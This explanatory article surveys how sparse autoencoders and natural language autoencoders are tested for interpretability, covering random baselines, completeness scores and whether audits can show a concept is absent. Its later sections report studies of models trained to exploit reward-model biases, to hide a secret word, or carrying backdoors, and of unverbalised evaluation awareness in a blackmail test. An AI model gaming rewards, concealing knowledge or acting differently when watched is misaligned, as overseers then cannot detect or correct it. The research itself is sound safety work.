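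These results make it much less likely that SAEs on trained language models find only patterns in the data. They give weaker grounds for trusting any one latent, because a trained model's dictionary also contains many latents for single tokens. A latent for "Stark" could be perfectly accurate and still reflect nothing the model learned.

### Good reconstruction, wrong concepts

Researchers can also test the method on artificial activations with known concepts, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so every SAE had the right size and sparsity.

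In one version of the test, where all 3,200 concepts were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with an almost entirely wrong dictionary.

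In the other version, some concepts were present on about one input in 16 and others on fewer than one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common ones, as the recovery principle would also predict.

The second result is less bad than it sounds, because concept frequencies vary so much that the most common 9% of concepts account for about 59% of all the activity. A dictionary that recovered only those would explain most of the variance. Explained variance gives common concepts far more weight than rare ones, while the recovery rate counts them all equally. Someone who wants to know what the network usually represents might reasonably prefer explained variance, but someone looking for a rare and dangerous concept would not.

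The artificial data may also be harder than real activations. When 20 random directions are active in 100 dimensions, each with strength 1, their overlaps add up to interference along an inactive direction with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45$. Roughly 40 of the 3,180 inactive concepts will then look at least as strong as a typical active one, twice the number that are actually active. For 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active, the same calculation gives only about five. Real concepts aren't random directions, so the comparison is rough, but failure in the artificial test doesn't imply equally bad failure in a language model.

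Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, which has correlated and hierarchical concepts. They trained each design at two sparsity settings and measured the average similarity between the true concepts and their closest latents. The best SAE explained 95% of the variance and had an average similarity of 0.83. The worst explained 77% and had an average of 0.31. They emphasise the low similarities, but the eight SAEs rank almost identically on the two measures, with one neighbouring pair swapped. On this evidence, explained variance is useful for choosing between dictionaries, even though a high value doesn't show that a dictionary is correct.

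Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check whether scores on other benchmarks track how well SAEs recover the true concepts. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs and added a perfect dictionary, whose latents matched the true concepts exactly. One benchmark was sparse probing, which limits a classifier to a few latents. On tasks that combined several concepts, its accuracy correlated at 0.82 with how closely the dictionaries matched the true concepts. But on tasks with a single concept, almost every SAE scored above 99%, although their average similarity to the true concepts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A benchmark that tests how well researchers can remove a misleading association did much worse, ranking 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the perfect dictionary.

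The usual interpretability score can't be checked this way, because artificial concepts have no names or meanings for a language model to describe. So nobody knows how closely that score tracks recovery.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues are best known here for a different test, on real activations. If a score depends on what an SAE has learned, they reasoned, it should drop sharply when part of the SAE stays random. They trained three such baselines:

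- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random patterns, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from an SAE trained in the ordinary way. After 5% of training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely changed.

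The paper reports that the baselines nearly matched ordinary SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The separate results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
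| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline nearly matched the ordinary SAE on every measure. The probing score in the summary comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was weaker at probing. Across two models and two SAE designs, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 single-latent probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

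The scores also need to be compared with those of a useless dictionary. Random guessing scores 0.5 in probing, so with five latents, the ordinary SAE is 0.349 above chance and the soft-frozen decoder is 0.223 above. The relative gap between them is much larger than in the raw scores.

The editing test has a similar floor. Researchers swap latent values to change one fact about a subject, such as the country that Paris is in, and check that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts are preserved. An edit that does nothing never changes the target fact but always preserves the others, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen dictionary for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and was exactly at chance in probing, but it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for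 an ordinary SAE. The similar scores mostly show that neither dictionary was much use for editing on that model.

On Gemma's layer 12, the completely random decoder scores 0.554, barely above this floor. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.728, which matches the ordinary SAE.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to random, but in a space with thousands of dimensions it leaves plenty of room to learn. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a latent's random starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely, both of length 1. At the limit,

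$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

The squared length of the learned part is $0.6^2=0.36$, so up to 36% of the direction can come from training. If $\mathbf{u}$ points exactly along a concept, the latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is nearly thirty times the chance level.

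Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen dictionary has practically no chance of containing a latent that starts with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept's direction. This rules out accurate directions. Even the latent that starts closest to the concept's direction could reach a similarity of only about 0.67, just short of the usual matching threshold of 0.7. The dictionary may still have learned something meaningful, though, because a direction with a similarity of 0.6 could be useful for editing.

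They also tried stricter limits. At a limit of 0.95, only about 10% of the squared length can be learned. Explained variance fell to 0.691 and the one-latent probing score to 0.637, but the editing score fell only to 0.681, still well above 0.5. This result supports their argument better than the result at the original limit, because it shows that editing can succeed with quite inaccurate directions. But even this limit allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a concept, about fifteen times the typical chance value. They didn't report interpretability scores for the stricter limits.

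### Which part earns the interpretability score?

The interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so it isn't surprising that people and models can describe their latents. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, and the ordinary one scored 0.90. This comparison can't show that interpretable firing patterns appear without learning, because the encoder had learned them.

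The frozen encoder tests that idea more directly. Each of its latents fires when the activation extends far enough in a random direction. About 30% of these latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5, while the ordinary SAE's latents averaged 0.90. Random firing patterns are therefore much harder to describe than learned ones, although a researcher who picked only the best latents could find some convincing examples. Korznikov and colleagues show one that seems to respond to words for kindness and other good qualities.

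All three baselines use activations from the trained Gemma. Their scores can't tell us whether the structure comes from the network or from the text, which is the question that the random-network experiments address. Each comparison tests a different null hypothesis, an assumption under which the score would be unimpressive:

| Comparison | What stays random | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised network | The model's weights | The text and the architecture are enough to produce the score |
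| Frozen decoder | The direction each latent adds | The score doesn't depend on learned directions |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each direction | The score doesn't depend on accurate directions |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern each latent looks for | The score doesn't depend on learned firing patterns |

Researchers often label a latent based on when it fires, then use its decoder direction to steer the model or to match the latent with others elsewhere. If a mostly random decoder barely lowers the interpretability score, that score gives almost no information about whether the direction is right, though the label may still be accurate.

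Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines and report the gap on each measure separately. The gaps would be more informative if researchers also reported the score of a dictionary that does nothing.

### Removing the same feature twice

A more recent paper, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), tests whether latents from separate SAE training runs do the same thing inside two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from every part of an image and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the most similar latent from an SAE trained with another random seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared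 size of the first change.

Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. The pass rate was 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as wide. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

This looks like a test that the frozen baselines finally fail, but they could hardly have passed it. At the layer where the removal happens, the relative difference between the two contributions is

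$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how similarly the two latents fire, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. The best possible value of $r$ is $c\rho$, which leaves a difference of $1-(c\rho)^2$. This difference is 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87, and random directions fall far below that. Li's test measures the output, not this layer, but on the first set of test images a rule based on the formula predicted the result for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The zeros therefore confirm that pairs don't pass by accident, but they don't show that a random decoder is useless for other kinds of editing.

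The formula also shows that the usual matching threshold is lenient, since two latents with a decoder similarity of exactly 0.7 differ by at least $1-0.7^2=0.51$ at that layer, twice what Li allows. Similar weights don't guarantee similar effects. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with decoder and encoder similarities above 0.7 still failed. A claim that a latent recurs across runs is much stronger if researchers have compared the effects of removing it.

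A latent that passes might still be a feature of the activations. Both SAEs are trained on the same data, so both could learn the giraffe latent, and removing either version would spoil the drawing in the same way. Li also wanted to know whether latents that pass have the same label in both dictionaries, but the available labels covered too few of them to tell.

### Choosing controls for a single latent

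Controls are most useful when researchers match them to the explanation they want to rule out. For a single latent, the main alternatives are these:

| Alternative explanation | Control | Evidence against the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The latent reflects the text alone | Train the same SAE on a randomised network | No comparable latent appears |
| Almost any direction would score as well | Score random directions in the same activations | They score much lower |
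| The latent is an accident of one run | Retrain the SAE and remove the latent's closest match | The match has the same effect |
| The method can't recover this kind of concept | Add known concepts of that kind to artificial data | The method recovers them |
| The network carries the information but doesn't compute with it | Change the latent, alone and in new combinations | Later layers respond as the label predicts |

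The last control is the most likely to expose the giraffe latent. The researcher would have to change only part of the pattern, for instance by giving an elephant the giraffe's neck length, because adding the latent's whole direction would produce a giraffe whether the network used one concept or fifty numbers. If the network draws a long-necked elephant, neck length is a better unit for that part of the network than "giraffe". But the researcher has to suspect that neck length matters before trying this.

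Interventions can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an edit can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Checking whether the model's activity normally varies along that pathway makes this mistake less likely.

None of these controls requires a full list of the network's concepts, but most require something besides the latent itself, such as another network or another dictionary. Sometimes the latent's own behaviour is enough to rule out an alternative. The Golden Gate Bridge latent activates on photographs and on texts in several languages. These inputs have few or no tokens in common, so we wouldn't expect a random network to represent them alike. This is strong evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet had learned to connect them. It doesn't show whether later layers use the bridge as one unit or, like the animal network, use more general properties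 that the bridge combines.

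## Can a complete set of concepts be readable by people?

Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, but researchers can infer almost nothing from this about what else the model has learned. To find out how much a set of features leaves out, they have to measure its completeness. They also want people to be able to read the set, but completeness and readability often conflict.

### Completeness for a single task

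Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, gave a formal measure for classifiers. They call a set of concepts complete if the strengths of those concepts on an input are enough to recover the model's prediction. They split a classifier at one layer and represent each concept as a direction in that layer's activations. For each input, they record how closely the activations match each direction. They then train a small network to turn these numbers back into activations, and run the rest of the classifier on the result. The completeness score is

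$$\eta=\frac{A_{\text{concepts}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy that anyone can get this way, $A_{\text{model}}$ is the accuracy of the original classifier, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes is right 90% of the time, and the concepts alone give 74%. The score is then $(0.74-0.10)/(0.90-0.10)=0.8$.

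If the score is too low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests labelling more concepts. But a low score doesn't show how many are missing. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that outputs "yes" whenever an odd number of its concepts are present, where each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others. If there are ten concepts, a researcher who knows nine can only guess the output, so the score is 0 even if all nine labels are correct. Adding the tenth concept raises the score to 1.

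Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts using Shapley values from game theory. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score, taken over every order in which the concepts could be added. In this example, each concept gets a tenth of the credit, although any nine of them score nothing. A concept's importance therefore depends on the rest of the set, even when its label doesn't.

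A set can also be complete without being readable. In the extreme case, every coordinate of the layer counts as a concept. If the method kept all the values, the small network could copy the activations and score 1, but people would learn nothing. Yeh and colleagues suggest that when a set scores high but people can't make sense of its concepts, the model may rely on concepts that are hard to explain.

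### Completeness for a language model

A language model predicts text of every kind, so researchers usually test an SAE by substituting its reconstruction for the real activations and measuring how much the model's loss rises. They often report the share of the loss "recovered", compared with setting the activations to zero:

$$R=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

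This number can make an SAE look much better than it is. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a series of forum comments, estimates that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time made a model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the SAE and 12 with zeros. The recovered share is 97%. But the estimate uses the Chinchilla scaling law, under which loss approaches a floor of about 1.7, and the part above the floor shrinks roughly as compute to the power −0.15. The SAE doubles the part above the floor from 0.3 to 0.6, which is equivalent to dividing the training compute by $2^{1/0.15}\approx100$.

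Replying to Bushnaq, one researcher agreed that the comparison with zeros gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda pointed out that the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find, so the compute figure is rough. But recovering 97% of the loss clearly doesn't mean an SAE has found 97% of the concepts.

Common concepts dominate any average over ordinary text, as they did in the artificial tests of SAEs, and the effect could be stronger in a real model. Templeton and colleagues speculate that concept frequencies might follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If a model had a billion concepts that followed this law, a dictionary of the 12 million most common would contain only 1.2% of the concepts but account for about 79% of concept occurrences.

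A more direct check is to choose concepts that the model has been shown to know and look for a latent for each one. The 60% figure for London boroughs comes from a check like this. Templeton and colleagues also tried chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The frequency a concept needed to get its own latent was similar in all four categories, so researchers could estimate a dictionary's coverage of concepts of a given frequency, at least for those with simple names.

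The SAE's training text closely resembled the model's, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's text or in the model's text mattered. If its frequency in the SAE's text matters, researchers could fill some gaps by changing that text.

### Is the rest a list of missing concepts?

The unexplained part of the activations might simply consist of concepts that don't have latents yet. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this is probably only partly true. They took public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activation vector with the best possible matrix $B$:

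$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}=B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{n}$$

If a missing concept is a direction, a linear function of $\mathbf{x}$ should recover much of its contribution, so that contribution should mostly appear in the linear error, $B\mathbf{x}$. The rest of the error, $\mathbf{n}$, is nonlinear. About half of the total error was linear, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs.

Wider dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error, as we would expect if they were learning missing features. But their nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, though it fell a little with width in some other layers. If the trend in the middle layers continues, no dictionary with that L0 will explain everything, however wide it is.

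Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered directions. Using a better method to choose latent strengths, with the same decoder, barely reduced the nonlinear error.

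The model uses the information in the nonlinear error. When the researchers added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to how much they restored. Part of what an SAE misses therefore affects the model's behaviour but may not consist of features that could be added to the dictionary. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error, but it also gives people more latents to read on every token.

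Auditors can at least see where a dictionary is failing by measuring its error on each token. Large SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as small ones. An auditor who finds no worrying latent on a token with a large error should give that result little weight.

### Longer lists and their combinations

A complete set of concepts would take many latents and a lot of training data, mainly because most concepts are rare. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, covering one-in-a-billion concepts would take about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues expect the necessary training data to grow in proportion to the number of features. Their largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as their smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents, because so many of its latents were dead.

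Reading a billion labels at ten seconds each would take a person more than 300 years. A language model could read them instead, but with an error rate of 1%, it would misjudge ten million of them.

Because of feature splitting, many of the extra entries would divide concepts the dictionary already has instead of adding missing ones. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest, so a reader has to work out which entries cover new subjects.

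Knowing what each latent means is also not enough to know what latents do together. A dictionary with $F$ latents has $F(F-1)/2$ pairs, which is about 72 trillion for 12 million live latents, not counting larger groups. Most pairs never matter, because few latents are active at once. If 300 are active on a token, they form only 44,850 pairs. Explaining one answer is therefore a much smaller job than checking everything a model might do.

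Studying neurons, as Cammarata proposes, would avoid part of this problem, because a list of all the neurons is complete from the start and has no reconstruction error. But the descriptions of those neurons may still be incomplete. If 3% of a model's million neurons had no good explanation, researchers could miss an important concept in any of those 30,000 neurons.

### Concepts without a human word

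Some features might be unreadable because people lack the concept. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People normally add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is over 12. The transformer instead used a method based on Fourier transforms, and researchers understood this method only afterwards.

The method adds numbers by turning them into angles. On a clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network did this with sines and cosines at several frequencies. A list of the numbers that activate one of its neurons would look arbitrary to anyone who didn't suspect the network was using waves. But mathematicians already had every concept needed to describe the method. Researchers can therefore mistake a concept they haven't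 recognised for one that people can't understand.

When no suitable word exists, people can invent one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for new words that let people refer to machine concepts and teach human concepts to machines. Such a word should be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. That rules out a separate name for every latent and a label as vague as "related to language".

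In the demonstrations, one new word controls the length of a model's responses and another makes them more varied. Both show that a model can learn to use an invented word. But people already understand length and variety, so neither shows that people can learn a concept that only the machine had.

The chess program AlphaZero provides better evidence of that. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge, then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions after studying these examples, so people can apparently learn to use a machine concept before they have a name for it.

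Four elite players are a small and unusual sample, and chess has clear rules and programs that can check the answers. An auditor studying a language model's unfamiliar concept might have no comparable way to check their understanding. The study shows that people can learn some new machine concepts, but not that they could learn all of them. Even if each concept were learnable, teaching an expert a few is a much smaller task than teaching one millions.

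### Describing an activation in prose

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$ of it. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced $\mathbf{h}$, reads the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises

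$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\text{Reconstructor}(z)\|_2^2$$

and has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be using to predict the next word. The researchers train the verbalizer to write these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. At this point the descriptions typically explain 30–40% of the variance.
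2. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards it for those that give the smallest reconstruction error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

The finished NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance. An NLA for the open model Gemma 3 27B rose from 38% to 71% in a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 GPUs. These figures are similar to the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs. They aren't directly comparable, though, because the models and layers differ and the NLA researchers first scale every activation to the same length.

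This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to mean what they appear to mean, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The explained variance fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

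False statements are a bigger problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted claims from NLA descriptions and checked them against the original text. NLAs made false claims at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce it. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

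These checks cover only claims about the text the model had read. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked against a known answer, so they need other evidence. In one test, researchers repeated the rabbit-couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and the NLA description suggested that this model also planned the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is decent evidence that the model had planned to use "rabbit", and it doesn't depend on the rest of the description being right.

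Good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the reconstructor is made from the original model. If a description conveys a passage's topic and style, the reconstructor might produce a similar activation from those cues alone. The description would then identify the activation without explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets up stricter tests by comparing the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer to an independent one, and by judging each claim separately instead of giving the whole description one score.

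Other researchers have tested whether NLAs reveal things that a model doesn't state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations on English essays reveal which of nine native languages the writer has. It also asks the model directly, in 32 phrasings, to establish whether the knowledge is hidden. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They used an NLA to describe how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

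An NLA has no latents, so researchers judge sentences instead of deciding whether a particular latent is a good unit. English can also describe a concept that has no name by combining familiar words, so the concept doesn't need its own entry. But the descriptions leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and researchers don't have a list of what the descriptions omit.

Completeness also still conflicts with legibility. A description of one activation runs to about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, the length of dozens of novels. Researchers have to either choose which tokens to describe or have another model summarise the descriptions.

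*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares NLAs with activation oracles, which answer a specific question about an activation. An oracle's answer leaves people less to read, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to what an NLA mentions unprompted. By the same reasoning, if nobody asked about a concept, its absence from a short description is only weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

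### Showing that something is there, or that it isn't

One well-tested feature or sentence can support the claim that a model represents X. The claim about the rabbit would still hold even if researchers later discovered a thousand other concepts in the same activation. But the claim that the model represents nothing of kind X also covers whatever they haven't found, so supporting it requires a search that would probably have found a concept of that kind if there were one.

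Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model has some dangerous concept, and a search would find it with probability $c$. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the concept is there becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

If the probability starts at 10%, a search that finds nothing reduces it to about 0.1% with 99% coverage, but only to 4.3% with 60% coverage, as for the London boroughs. With 1% coverage, the probability is still 9.9%, so the search provides almost no evidence.

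A dictionary needs good coverage only of the relevant kind of concept. It could cover nearly all common nouns and still be useless for rare strategies of deception. If the kind is small and well defined, such as the 26 possible first letters of a word, researchers can check every member directly. If it is open-ended, they can estimate coverage from similar concepts that the model is known to have, but they have to assume that the dangerous concepts are no harder to find than those.

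An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how this assumption can fail. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit biases it believed reward models had. (Reward models score a model's answers during training.) One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. An SAE trained on general text had features for individual biases, including the chocolate one, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. An auditor who searched the SAE's features for that idea might have concluded that the model lacked it.

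Automated auditors with an NLA could discover the idea, even without access to the target's training data. But when the researchers trained an NLA at a later layer, its descriptions didn't mention reward models, though they often mentioned the individual biases. Relying on that layer alone would have been just as misleading.

NLAs also missed things in tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 realises that researchers are evaluating it. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten, the model never expressed it in its output. These descriptions are useful for claiming that a concept is present. But in one test, where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about its suspicion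 of being evaluated more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

A verbalizer may be unable to put some information into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unusual behaviour, may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it could have similar blind spots, although its descriptions aren't the same as a model reporting on itself.

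These limits matter for a safety plan in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers might one day list all of a model's features and so gain confidence that it would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. For this to work, the list would have to include every feature of the dangerous kind, and the labels would have to be right on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. Researchers would also have to rule out dangerous combinations of harmless features. One missing feature could invalidate the argument, though it would hardly affect a claim that some other feature is present.

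Even a complete list of a model's concepts wouldn't show whether the model is deceptive, because a capable model needs a concept of deception to process a crime novel or detect a scam. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading too much into their existence, since a model can represent lying without lying. An auditor usually wants to know whether deception is driving a particular answer. Checking this requires a much less complete set of concepts than guaranteeing something about the whole model, because the auditor can concentrate on what is active at the time. But they still have to account for the activity that the features don't explain.

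Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing whole models into interpretable parts but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. This work includes monitoring for misalignment that models don't express in words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason for the change is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. An investigation into why a model misbehaved can succeed by finding one important cause, but a monitor has to do more, because people will take it as evidence that nothing is wrong when the monitor raises no alarm.
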